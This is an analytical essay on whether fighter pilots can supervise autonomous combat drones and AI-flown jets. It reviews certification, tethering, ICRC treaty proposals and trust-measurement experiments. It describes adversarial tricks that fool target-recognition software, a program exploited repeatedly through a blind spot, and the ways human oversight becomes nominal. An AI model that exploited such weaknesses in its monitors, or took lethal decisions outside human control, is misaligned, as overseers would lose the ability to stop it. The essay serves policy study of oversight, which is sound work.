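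*Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the congressional watchdog GAO, casts doubt on how much a lack of time explains the shootdown. Officials from the operation told GAO they saw no reason for the pilots' urgency. Each pilot made a single pass, at a speed, height and distance that made it unlikely he would see the helicopters' markings. The wingman could not positively identify the helicopters and failed to tell his leader. A commander aboard the AWACS had the authority to call off the attack. The pilots did not report to him as the rules required, although the accident board concluded that he knew about the intercept anyway. A second pass or one radio call might have prevented the shootdown. Fixing some of these failures of discipline and communication is cheaper than building an autonomous fighter.

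The F-15 pilots were also identifying the helicopters themselves, so their mistake is evidence more about human identification than about supervising a machine. It also doesn't show how often an autonomous fighter would make such mistakes. An autonomous fighter would have lacked the same message from the AWACS, and its electronic identification would have failed in the same way. It would then have had to distinguish between two types of helicopter while flying fast, using the kind of image recognition that Cummings considered deeply flawed a quarter of a century later.

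### Later versions

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), Cummings called for a moratorium on using generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to control or guide weapons. She wanted it to last until researchers can predict when such systems will hallucinate, or make things up. She did not think a human supervisor would solve the problem, because a stream of false information would overload the supervisor and time pressure would push them towards approving whatever they saw.

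Much of Cummings's evidence comes from tests of GPT-4, released in 2023, and is a poor guide to what current models can do. Her demand that developers be able to predict failures doesn't depend on those results. It applies more to some of a CCA's functions than to others, since the aircraft can fly without generative AI. Cummings credits older machine learning and conventional software with making drones highly reliable at basic flying and at following rules. She doubts their reliability in situations that the rules don't cover and that require judgement.

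Cummings also criticised Elbaum and Panter, who had argued in Foreign Affairs that human control is "often more nominal than real" and that AI should work without excessive human intervention once fighting begins. She shares much of their pessimism about human supervisors but doesn't share their confidence in AI. One can therefore accept nearly all of this camp's claims about overloaded pilots and still oppose letting the drone choose its targets.

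Kendall is more optimistic. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) reports that he told a roundtable in July 2026 that AI should decide whom to kill once it is better than people at making that decision. He added that the Air Force would have to be confident that the AI was better, and that it should beat people at their best, not only when they are tired or afraid.

He added that the Air Force would have to be confident of it, and that the machine should beat people at their best, not only when they are tired or afraid.

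Kendall's main evidence was his own ride in the AI-flown F-16 in May 2024. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In F-16 Dogfight, AI and Human Pilots Are ‘Roughly an Even Fight’* that the software fought roughly evenly against a pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience. Fortune (2024) reported that some versions were already beating human pilots. This is good evidence that software can outfly people, but weak evidence about how well it can decide whom to kill, because in a practice dogfight everyone knows which aircraft is the opponent.

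Kendall also suggested using simulators to check whether operators' interventions are necessary. That would test whether the drone does better without its supervisor, which is the claim this camp most needs to establish.

### Why software might be cheaper

When an F-22 pilot retires, her replacement has to learn to fly from the beginning, but an air force can copy a trained program into all 500 aircraft of a fleet. It can also pass on experience through the program. The X-62A's software learned in a simulator, was tested in flight and then went back to the simulator with the new data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader for a historic ride* (2024). Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall expected the future to be smaller and cheaper uncrewed jets.

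The big savings from autonomy come from flying fewer crewed aircraft, which an air force could do while still supervising its drones. If developing a program costs as much as training 300 pilots, and copying it costs nothing, it pays for itself once it has replaced 300 pilots. But ending the supervision of a CCA doesn't replace the F-22 pilot who supervises it, because she is still needed to fly her own aircraft. It frees her attention and saves the displays and the hours she spends learning to supervise. The data link may still be needed, since the air force will probably want the drone's sensor data and a way to call it home.

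Copying a program also copies its mistakes, so 500 copies might all misjudge the same contact in the same way, which 500 pilots are unlikely to do. Cummings concedes that the physical test ranges she wants for certification would be very expensive. Planning Tomahawk strikes also takes a lot of skilled labour. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, challenges the broader assumption that a country can win with more machines and fewer people. It argues that wars for survival between technological equals escalate until only large numbers of humans can settle them.

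### What certification would have to prove

Cummings has never claimed that the necessary tests exist. In 2019 she wrote that engineers did not know how to test such systems for errors, and in 2025 she was still calling for a new science of testing and certification. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), she repeated that weapons move too fast for meaningful human oversight and added that the US government had significantly cut its AI testing workforce.

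One difficulty is the number of trials needed. If a drone classifies 3,000 friendly aircraft without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Testers would also need to know how often pilots err in the same conditions, and to agree on which conditions count as the same. A software update could put some of the results in doubt. An aircraft that switches between two companies' programs in flight, as the YFQ-44A did, would need a separate certificate for each program.

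Simulators make it practical to run thousands of trials, but they contain only the situations that someone thought to include. Cummings's 2026 paper uses self-driving cars to show how much designers can fail to anticipate. In data on crashes in California in 2023, half involved possible false detections, typically a car braking for an obstacle that wasn't there and being hit from behind. Another 33 per cent involved unexpected actions by other people, 10 per cent missed detections and 7 per cent planning mistakes. Designers had anticipated only the last two kinds, which made up 17 per cent of the crashes. The other two kinds emerged on real roads. Self-driving cars have had years of ordinary traffic in which such faults could appear, but an enemy will keep its best tactics hidden until a war.

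One answer is to certify the drone for narrow conditions and have it hold fire outside them. That works for limits the drone can measure, such as its position or the time. It works less well for unfamiliar contacts, because image-recognition software can mislabel them with high confidence and so fail to flag them as unusual. The F-22 pilot might catch the error, for instance if she has just heard on the radio that a friendly jet's identification equipment has failed.

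Defenders of autonomy can fairly reply that people cope badly with surprises too. In 2023 a Russian jet flew close to an American MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller, and the Air Force lost the drone. Cummings writes that the drone had no rules for that situation and that time delays kept its remote crew from stepping in. Defenders can also point out that nobody has certified the human supervisor. An air force that demands proof that the drone is safe alone should demand the same proof that adding a busy pilot makes it safer.

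That reply justifies testing both arrangements, and several recent proposals combine certification with human judgement. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require AI systems to meet standards for oversight, robustness and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. It argues that design largely determines the conditions for oversight. But it would still keep semi-autonomous operation as the default and treat fully autonomous attacks as exceptions for particular missions. Deveraux's monograph for the US military (2026) also makes certification one pillar of a framework for using autonomous weapons. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) agrees with Cummings that "meaningful" is too vague, but proposes "mindful" control, based on deliberate, conscious judgement, instead of giving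 up on control.

None of this helps an air force that cannot yet certify its drone and whose pilot cannot supervise it in time. Cummings described this problem in 2025, writing that generative AI was too unreliable to deploy without close supervision, which combat would make extremely difficult, if not impossible. She argued for keeping it out of weapons until that changed.

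## The case for limiting autonomy to what people can supervise

Cummings would keep one kind of AI out of weapons until engineers can predict its failures. Others go further and would reduce the machine's role wherever a person can't properly supervise it, either because they doubt that the technology works or because they think people should make any decision to kill, however well it works.

### Doubts from inside the Air Force

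Four officers, including Browne and Harp, wrote *Ready, Fire, Aim*, a 2025 article in a US Air Force journal. Together they have thousands of hours in drones and stealth fighters. They want the Air Force to use AI, but they think it is planning a fleet around an ability that doesn't exist yet. They call this ability tactical autonomy, which means an aircraft doing a fighter pilot's job at the front of the battle.

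They acknowledge that the benefits would be large. The service could absorb losses of cheap aircraft without crews, and a software update could give them all a new skill. They write that if the service were on a credible path to such a fleet, it should commit totally. But they think perception, data and deception are all obstacles.

A fighter's displays don't give a clean picture of the battle. They can show friendly aircraft as enemies, enemies as friends, tracks where nothing is flying and empty sky where something is. A good pilot notices that the picture doesn't add up and looks for more information. According to the officers, AI pilots won their best-known fights without having to do this. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials in 2020, software beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, but it had the opponent's exact position, speed and direction throughout, and the human didn't. When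 the AI-flown X-62A fought a real aircraft, the opponent sent it an uninterrupted feed of high-quality information. (The Air Force also corrected a press release about Kendall's flight after the officers questioned how much flying it credited to the AI.)

Software also has little modern air combat to learn from. The last two documented American kills of crewed fighters were in 1999 and 2017. Simulators can supply practice, but they model radar, data links and enemy tactics imperfectly. The officers say a small change can upset a trained program, and cite a breast-cancer detector whose accuracy fell from 93 to 70 per cent when researchers moved it to a different hospital.

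An enemy would cause such errors on purpose. When researchers put small stickers on a stop sign, a program classified it as a speed limit sign with more than 90 per cent confidence. Others made imperceptible changes to radar images, which caused target-recognition software to misclassify military vehicles such as tanks up to 64 per cent of the time. Because such programs often assign high confidence to wrong answers, the word "hostile" on the F-22 pilot's screen might look just as certain when an enemy had tricked the drone.

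### How well the evidence has aged

Some of the officers' evidence was out of date when they published it, and more of it is now. They wrote that companies such as Waymo had yet to deploy fully autonomous vehicles successfully, but Waymo had been selling driverless rides to the public since 2020, and by mid-2025 it was doing so in several American cities. The comparison with self-driving cars still has some force, because Waymo maps its streets in advance and other drivers aren't trying to destroy its cars.

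The officers also wrote that the most advanced algorithms could only regurgitate their training data in complex ways, and quoted an expert who saw almost no progress in transferring knowledge between domains. Those claims are now out of date. General-purpose models work across many fields and have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The record of IBM's Watson, which won a quiz show in 2011 and then disappointed in medicine, doesn't show what these models can do.

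KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, lost more than 97 per cent of its games against a rival program trained to find its weaknesses. The officers mistakenly attribute those wins to amateurs, though a strong amateur did later beat KataGo using the rival program's method. The example still shows that a program can be far better than people on average and have a blind spot that an opponent can exploit repeatedly. An enemy who found one in a CCA could use it against every aircraft running the same software.

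The officers described their three problems as closer to insurmountable barriers than technical hurdles, which now looks too strong. The formation flight that Stassis reported is progress, but to answer the officers fully, CCAs would have to fly the same tactics against opponents who hide, jam and deceive.

### The trouble with tethering

The obvious precaution with an unreliable drone is to tether it, so that it fights only while a human can contact it. According to Browne and colleagues, the Air Force accepted this reluctantly. In early 2023 its leaders said that CCAs had to operate "untethered with a high level of autonomy", because an enemy would try to block their radio links. By late 2024 they wanted the aircraft under "tight control" over line-of-sight communications, which are radio links that fail if terrain or the curve of the Earth lies between the two aircraft. Kendall, then Air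 Force Secretary, said that a CCA that lost communications would by default return to base, "which takes them out of the fight".

The officers call this a forced retreat. It may have been less sudden than that suggests, since the news story they cite for the 2023 position has a headline about preparing for both "tethered" and "untethered" operations.

As of 2026, the Air Force is still starting with a human in a nearby fighter, according to *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026). But the F-35 test that spring used a satellite link, which could put a controller far beyond line of sight. It is unclear what a production CCA will do if its link fails, and the Air Force appears not to have published a current rule for this.

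Suppose the F-22 pilot has approved the contact as a target, and the link fails while the left-hand drone is on its way to attack. The drone could go home, and the enemy might escape. It could circle and wait, which would make it easier to find and shoot down. Or it could finish the attack. The pilot would still have chosen the target, as the Pentagon's directive requires of a semi-autonomous weapon. But if she heard on the radio a minute later that the contact was friendly, she couldn't call the drone off.

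The officers object to tethering partly because a drone that can fight without communications is most useful when the enemy has cut them, which is when a tethered drone has to leave. Until then, the drone adds to the work of a pilot who already has too much. Glancing at her two drones took 40 per cent of her time. If the drones were unreliable and she looked twice as often, it would take 80 per cent, and she would still have to give orders and fly her jet.

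Tethering also makes the pilot's jet a more valuable target. If she commands two drones, shooting her down removes three aircraft from the battle, while shooting down a drone removes only one. An enemy trying to remove as many aircraft as possible should therefore aim at her unless her jet is more than three times as hard to hit as a drone, or five times if she commands four drones. Jamming could send all her drones home without a shot. A second F-22 might take over the drones of the first, but its pilot would then have twice as many to supervise. The officers say that researchers have not studied these effects enough. They also ask how many of the analyses behind the Air Force's plans assumed that drones would be untethered, or that tethered drones would work without problems.

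Given these objections, an air force can't count a tethered drone as an extra fighter on days when the link is likely to fail. Tethering can still be useful, because a drone that goes home can fight the next day and hasn't attacked anyone without supervision.

### Waiting and its risks

Browne and colleagues want CCAs to stay in development until they have proved effective against realistic opponents and pilots have judged them useful. Until then, they argue, the Air Force should buy only enough early models to experiment with, keep buying crewed fighters, and spend more on data links, long-range weapons and better ways for people to control drones. If the drones turn out to be revolutionary, it can buy more later. The Air Force was planning for 1,000 CCAs when the officers wrote. Its present target of at least 500 by 2032 is still far more than an experiment requires.

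The natural objection to waiting is that a rival could field large numbers of cheap autonomous aircraft first and win before the cautious side caught up. Planning to buy more later may be too slow, because a factory that builds 100 aircraft a year needs five years to build 500, and squadrons then have to learn to use them. Peacetime tests also can't fully reproduce an enemy's deceptions, so an air force that insisted on complete proof might not get it until it was at war.

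Buying drones early can also lose a war. The officers point to the US Navy's littoral combat ship, a small warship meant to solve many problems at once. The head of the Navy asked to retire many of the ships, some less than three years old, because they "did not work out technically". An air force that had given up crewed fighters to pay for drones would be in serious trouble if the drones failed the same way. The officers therefore make a stronger case for keeping the crewed force than for how few drones to buy.

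As a middle course, the Air Force could build the airframes now, limit them to what pilots can supervise, and add autonomy as the tests allow. Its separate contracts for aircraft and software make this practical. In the meantime, it would have a large fleet of drones that depend on pilots' supervision, with all the weaknesses the officers describe.

### A person at the controls without control

Better software would not satisfy the legal and moral critics. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that armed forces have already let human control over some weapons become a formality. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, which find, track and shoot at incoming aircraft and missiles, and examined several failures in detail, including the 2003 Patriot shootdowns of friendly jets.

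Bode and Watts describe how operators gradually went from aiming weapons to watching them. During the Second World War, a US Navy gunner followed an aircraft by hand while his gunsight corrected for its movement. Supersonic aircraft and faster missiles then left people less time to react, so engineers automated more of the work with each upgrade. This brought the difficulties that Bainbridge described, with only seconds to correct a mistake. Bode and Watts call such roles minimal but "impossibly complex".

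They call human control "meaningless" in two senses. In a particular attack, speed and complexity can leave the operator unable to deliberate. Over the decades, people's control has also come to mean less and less. Requiring the operator's approval may not prevent this, because at machine speed the approval can become a brief chance to object.

A legal requirement for human control can lose its meaning in the same way. Since 1987 US law has allowed missile defences such as the Patriot to use lethal fire only by "affirmative human decision", but it has never defined the phrase. John Hawley, the Army psychologist who co-wrote the 2005 primer on air defence, is quoted by Bode and Watts as saying that little more than "a warm body" at the control station can meet the requirement. Bode and Watts fear that states come to see such arrangements as appropriate just because they have used them for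 so long, and that diplomats may then write the same low standard into a treaty.

They would have the law require the person who makes a targeting decision to understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, to understand the situation, and to be able to examine the machine's choice critically instead of trusting it too readily. She should also be able to abort the attack. The F-22 pilot might understand the situation from her own radar and still fail the other conditions if the drone had switched to unfamiliar software that morning or gave her only ten seconds to object.

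The failures that Bode and Watts examine show how control can break down, but not how often. They chose these cases because investigators had published what the operators did, and an operator who stops a mistaken shot may leave no public record. Air defence is also an imperfect guide to CCAs. Its crews may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a pilot on patrol can sometimes keep her distance and wait. But air defence crews don't have to fly a fighter while they decide.

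### Red Cross proposals and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. An ICRC official stressed in August 2026 that it is not asking for a ban on all of them, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines them much as the Pentagon's directive does, as weapons that select and attack targets themselves. Autonomous navigation doesn't count. A CCA that flies itself but attacks only targets the pilot has picked is therefore not an autonomous weapon under this definition, but it becomes one if she sends it to search an area and attack what it finds.

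The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and any whose behaviour and effects their users can't understand, predict and explain. It says that weapons using machine learning are likely to be unpredictable in this sense. It would allow other autonomous weapons under strict limits:

- They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships.
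- Their users would have to limit the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- They could operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- A person would have to be able to supervise them, step in and switch them off "to the maximum extent feasible". Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would need a way to destroy or disable itself.

A CCA hunting enemy fighters over open sea could meet several of these conditions. A fighter is military by nature, and although a pilot is inside, the drone would be looking for an aircraft rather than a person. The ICRC draws a similar line between mines that people set off, which most states have banned, and anti-vehicle mines, which remain legal. The drone's behavior would be harder to predict if machine learning chose its targets, and an airliner might enter the area. A tethered CCA that made its weapons safe and flew home when it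 lost its link would come close to meeting the ICRC's last condition, but it would have the military drawbacks that the Air Force officers describe.

The ICRC is less dismissive of existing practice than Bode and Watts are. It notes that operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, which it considers a useful limit, though not always an effective one. Bode and Watts argue that some of those operators can't intervene meaningfully. This difference matters for a treaty because a supervision requirement would achieve little if a person with three seconds and no independent information could satisfy it.

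Governments have been discussing a treaty within the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. By summer 2026 their experts had a draft text that required human judgement and control, required testing in realistic conditions, and banned weapons whose effects users couldn't anticipate and limit. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations, but objected that it had no ban on targeting people and that the drafters had removed the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

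The member states did not agree to negotiate a treaty. On November 21, 2026, they gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an agreement and put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule any one state can block an agreement. Brazil's ambassador said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

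The fear of losing to a less scrupulous rival is also an argument for a treaty, because an air force that limits itself takes a smaller military risk if its rivals accept the same limits. But an inspector examining a CCA on the ground can't easily tell whether its software will wait for a human, since an update could change that. States that expect others to cheat therefore have less reason to sign.

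### Opposite remedies for the same weakness

Supporters of limits agree with Cummings that a busy pilot with a few seconds to decide is a poor safeguard. They would restrict the machine to what a person can keep up with, while Cummings would move the human decision to an earlier stage, where a commander approves the target and engineers certify the weapon. The two sides differ partly because they disagree about what tests can prove, and partly because they want human control to achieve different things.

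| | If tests show that the drone identifies targets better than pilots | If no test can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings | Let it attack within conditions that a commander has approved | Keep a human in control, or keep the software out of weapons |
| Browne and colleagues | Buy more drones | Buy only enough to experiment |
| Bode and Watts | Keep a person who can question each targeting decision | Keep the same requirement |
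| ICRC | Allow it against military objects, within strict limits | Ban it as unpredictable |

On present evidence, Cummings, the Air Force officers and the ICRC are closer in their views than their remedies suggest. Cummings and the officers both want proof before they trust the machine, and either could change their minds if they got it. The ICRC's limits on target, area and time resemble the conditions a commander would set under Cummings's scheme. But if a machine proved superior, Cummings thinks there would be an obligation to use it, while the ICRC would still forbid using it to target people.

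Bode and Watts disagree with Cummings more deeply. They accept that design and operating limits matter, but think the interaction between person and machine at the moment of use is decisive. Nobody can learn from a certificate issued months earlier that the aircraft ahead is a friendly one with broken equipment. Cummings could answer that the pilot may not know this either, and that a person's presence doesn't help if they can't do anything useful at that moment.

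Limits on autonomy also leave room for human error. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that the crew disregarded instruments that were working correctly. If software proved less likely to make that mistake, a rule that kept people in charge could lead to more civilian deaths. Discussing a later shootdown, they argue that blaming human error distracts from how automated technology shapes what operators do. That argument is good when the technology misled or overloaded the operators, but weaker when it gave them correct information.

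The ICRC holds that the laws of war require people to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that they remain accountable for that judgement and can't hand it to a machine. A commander may make the judgement in advance, but only if she can foresee every attack the weapon might carry out. This position doesn't depend on whether people or machines make fewer mistakes. A lower error rate doesn't settle the matter for someone who thinks a person must answer for each decision to kill, but someone who values human control mainly because it saves lives will want to know how many more or fewer people would die under the rule.

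## Whether a pilot can watch an AI fly while doing other work

The three camps disagree partly about values, which experiments can't settle. But each camp also makes assumptions that researchers can test about how well a busy pilot can keep track of an AI and stop it in time. The pilot has the least time to stop the AI when it is flying her own jet.

### A time budget

To step in, a pilot has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The following times are illustrative, not measured. A pilot who is already looking in the right place might take one second to notice, two to understand, one to decide and half a second to press the switch that disconnects the AI. The jet then takes another half-second to respond, for a total of five seconds. If two fighters are closing on each other at 600 metres a second, they come 3 kilometres closer in that time, including 300 metres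 while the pilot presses the switch.

A pilot doing other work must look up before she can notice a problem with the AI's flying. If she glances at it once every ten seconds, a problem that starts at a random moment goes unseen for five seconds on average and ten at most, so she needs between five and fifteen seconds in all to notice it and respond. At 600 metres a second, that is 3 to 9 kilometres.

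| Problem | Time before it is too late | Pilot who watches constantly | Pilot who glances every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another jet is 600 metres ahead on a collision course | 1 second | Too late | Too late |
| The jet is diving at 250 metres a second, 1,000 metres above the sea | At most 4 seconds | Too late | Too late |
| The AI is closing too fast for a gun attack | 8 seconds | In time | In time about 3 times in 10 |
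| A second enemy fighter appears 30 kilometres away | 50 seconds | In time | In time |
| Fuel is running low | Several minutes | In time | In time |

The pilot's attention makes the most difference in the gun attack. She has three seconds to spare, so she succeeds only if her next glance comes within that time. Glancing every five seconds would double her chances to 6 in 10, but it would also double the time she takes from her other work. Better displays or training might help her in the gun attack, but they would make almost no difference in the collision or the dive.

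The speeds are realistic. In the 2023 dogfights, the X-62A and the crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart.

Engineers therefore have to decide before takeoff how low the jet may fly and how close it may come to another aircraft. Some fighters already carry Auto-GCAS, a system that does part of this by taking the controls when the jet is about to hit the ground. It had saved at least eleven lives by early 2022, according to Sue Halpern's New Yorker article, which Low (2022) reposted as *Air Force AI Fighter Pilots Are Strapped In*. During testing it sometimes pulled up for no reason, and test pilots stayed wary of it for years.

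A newer system, Guardrails, restrains the jet more gradually. It uses a control barrier function, a rule that limits how fast the aircraft may approach a boundary. In the simplest version, if *h* is the height above a minimum altitude, the rule is d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*, where α is a constant the engineers choose. With α at 0.2 per second, the jet may descend at up to 250 metres a second when it is 1,250 metres above the minimum, at up to 100 when it is 500 metres above, and not at all at the minimum. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a week of flights in which a human flew the X-62A and the system blended her commands with those of a backup controller. Guardrails passed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The same approach should restrain an AI, although these flights didn't test that.

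Showing the pilot what the AI will do next would also give them more time to step in. Phil Chu, a science adviser to DARPA's ACE programme, told Halpern that four seconds' notice would be "a very long time". On the budget above, that notice would let a watching pilot finish intervening one second after a bad manoeuvre began, instead of five. But in a dogfight the AI's next move depends on what the opponent does, so a four-second forecast will sometimes be wrong. Peter Hancock, a psychologist who studies trust in technology, doubted that a person should be involved in the fastest decisions at all. He compared them to firing an air bag, which would be useless if it had to wait for the driver.

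### A pilot who wouldn't leave the AI alone

Under ACE's plan, the pilot would manage the wider battle while the software flew her jet. DARPA therefore needed to know how much pilots would watch the software while doing other work. It funded experiments at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, which fits aircraft and simulators with sensors that track a pilot's eyes, heartbeat and other bodily signals.

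Halpern watched one of these experiments in May 2021. An Air National Guard pilot sat in a simulator wearing a virtual-reality headset while an AI flew his simulated F-16 in a series of dogfights. On a cockpit display he played a simple game in which his eight blue aircraft had to shoot down eight red ones. The researchers tracked how often and how long he looked up from the game to check on the AI. He could end a fight by disconnecting the AI, which was called "paddling off". Without telling him, the researchers had set up some fights for him to win and others to put him in danger.

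This comes close to a test with planted mistakes. Katharine Woodruff, who interviewed the pilots afterwards, said they mostly trusted the AI when it behaved properly and took over when it didn't. One exception was a pilot who had recently ejected from an aircraft and was deeply suspicious of the technology. Her account is encouraging for the idea of supervising by command, but it is an interviewer's impression, not a count of dangers caught and missed.

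The pilot Halpern watched was another exception. He switched the AI off during a fight in which he was in no immediate danger and might have gained the advantage. He said he wanted to "figure out my limits with the A.I." A graduate student who had helped design the experiment told him that he had violated its premise, and that the programme would need to push pilots like him to leave the AI on. But a new supervisor has to learn where the software becomes dangerous, and a simulator is the right place to do that. The episode shows that a pilot can switch an AI off without distrusting it, which makes it harder to measure trust by counting how often pilots do so.

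### Nine pilots in the air

The laboratory then moved the work into the air, in L-29 jet trainers. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which nine pilots flew nine short combat scenarios. In each, the pilot did a mission-management task while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled the jet in a dogfight. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, measured their workload as they flew and scored them on the mission task, to find out whether a pilot's trust in the agent could be measured during a flight instead of by asking afterwards.

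One measure was the cross-check ratio. Pilots use "cross-check" to mean moving their eyes regularly between instruments, but here it means checking on the AI. A simple way to calculate the ratio is to divide the time a pilot spends watching the AI fly by the time she spends on her other task. If she watches the AI for 12 seconds of a minute and works on the mission for the other 48, the ratio is 0.25. A pilot who trusts the AI less should watch it more, so her ratio should be higher.

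The second measure was disengagement, when the pilot took control from the AI. The third was mental workload, on the theory that a pilot who worries about what the AI is doing works harder. Highland and colleagues compared all three measures with conventional trust ratings and concluded that the measures were possible indicators of trust, but they could not yet say whether the pilots trusted the AI too much, too little or about the right amount.

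Trust can be too high only in comparison with something else. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) defines it using three probabilities: how likely the AI is to succeed at a task, how likely the pilot thinks the AI is to succeed, and how likely the pilot would be to succeed if she flew the aircraft herself. Glenn Taylor, who worked at SoarTech, the company DARPA hired to build a model of pilots' trust, took the definition from two earlier researchers. The pilot trusts the AI too much if she thinks it is better than she is when it is worse, and too little if she thinks it is worse when it is better.

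Suppose a pilot would survive a certain kind of fight 80 times in 100 and believes the AI would survive it 90 times, so she leaves the AI alone and gets on with her mission. That is the right choice if the AI would really survive 95 times, but a dangerous mistake if it would survive only 70. She looks up from her work equally often in both cases because her belief is the same. Eye tracking can therefore give some evidence of what she believes about the AI, but it can't show whether she is right.

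Eye tracking can mislead even as a guide to what a pilot believes about the AI. She may stop checking on it because she trusts it, or because the mission task has absorbed her and she has forgotten about it. In the second case she is out of the loop, but a low cross-check ratio would make her look confident in the AI. Measuring workload and scoring the mission task both help to tell the two cases apart, but not with certainty.

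Disengagements are also ambiguous, since a pilot may take over even when the software hasn't failed. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that test pilots in a small Canadian aeroplane sometimes took over on the taxiway because the software accelerated and braked too gently for their taste, although the engineers thought it was performing as it should.

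Testers need many hours of flying to learn how reliable the AI is. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran ACE until 2021, proposed judging combat software by its hours per disengagement, much as developers of self-driving cars count miles per disengagement. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) contrasts the hundreds of millions of miles behind commercial cars with the "very few" flight hours behind air combat software. His measure works only if the supervisor is paying attention, because a pilot who never looked up would never disengage the AI, and it would seem more reliable than it was.

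The nine pilots are also a small and unusual group. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Air Force test pilots made the L-29 flights. Test pilots know how to assess an unfamiliar machine while flying it, so an ordinary squadron pilot might divide her attention less well.

### When the work gets harder

A pilot's average workload can hide the moments that matter most. If she uses 30 per cent of her capacity during the approach to a fight and 95 per cent as the two jets pass each other, her average may look comfortable, but she has almost no capacity left for supervision when the AI is flying closest to another aircraft. Thompson's Iowa thesis (2022), *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, therefore studied workload in separate phases of air combat while an AI pilot flew. It examined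 features of the fight, such as the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions, and features of the cockpit, such as how many tasks the pilot had and what information she could see.

If the pilot's workload rises reliably as the jets get closer together, a display could hold back routine messages whenever they are near each other. Her other work would then pause at the most demanding moments, but her colleagues would have to manage without her for those seconds.

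*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024) describes a simulator experiment in which people who weren't pilots worked as crew on a reconnaissance mission alongside an automated pilot. Their situation awareness fell as the researchers gave them more to do. With an autopilot built around waypoints, 70.3 per cent of participants passed a question that tested awareness, but only 44.4 per cent did with one built to avoid collisions. The collision-avoiding autopilot damaged the aircraft less and made the team's performance more predictable. Fighter pilots would probably stay more aware, but the result fits Bainbridge's point that safer automation can leave its supervisor less ready to take over.

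### Telling the pilot where to look

The Iowa laboratory next tried to improve pilots' attention as well as measure it. In Smith and Schnell (2026), *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, pilots again did combat-related tasks during live manoeuvres while an AI was supposedly flying, this time with and without an "attention calibration system". The system tracked each pilot's gaze, head position, workload and performance, and used cues to direct the pilot's attention where it was needed. With the system on, pilots did better at their tasks, trusted the AI more and had a lower workload.

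For the F-22 pilot, such a system would mainly shorten the time before she looks up. In the gun attack, she has eight seconds to stop the AI and needs five once she is looking, so a cue that made her look within three seconds would let her stop it every time instead of 3 times in 10. It would also spare her some unnecessary glances when the AI was flying well, which could explain why both workload fell and performance rose.

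Smith and Schnell's abstract gives the direction of each change but not its size or the number of pilots, so the system may have helped a lot or barely at all. The rise in trust is good only if the pilots had trusted the AI too little before. If they had already trusted it too much, the system made their judgement worse while making the flight feel easier. The agents' control of the aircraft was also simulated, so although the pilots felt real turns, the experiment couldn't show how well they would handle a real program's mistakes.

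A cue also has to come from a system that can detect the problem. SoarTech faced this difficulty when it designed displays for ACE. Taylor describes three that the company tried in a virtual-reality headset. One showed whether the AI classified the jet as on the offensive, on the defensive or neither. Another estimated the chance of winning within the next 30 seconds. The third warned of sharp manoeuvres a few seconds ahead so that the pilot could brace for them.

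Pilots found the first display useful, though some wanted it to appear only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to calculate, and an unreliable estimate would be little use. The manoeuvre warning was not fully working when the pilots tried it. SoarTech also found that it depended heavily on the AI's developers for trustworthy information. If the AI misjudges a fight, a display based on its judgement will falsely reassure the pilot, which is the same weakness as the "hostile" label on the F-22 pilot's screen.

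The AI also revised its assessment several times a second, faster than a pilot could follow, so Taylor concluded that displays had to show the changes more slowly. A slower display is easier to read but slightly out of date. To calibrate trust properly, a display must sometimes lower the pilot's trust in the AI, and few software companies will be eager to build one that does.

### What happened aboard the X-62A

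The best-known evidence that a person can safely supervise an AI-flown fighter comes from the X-62A, a US Air Force Test Pilot School aircraft. In December 2022, AI programs from four organisations flew it against simulated opponents with a safety pilot aboard. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences between the flights and the simulations.

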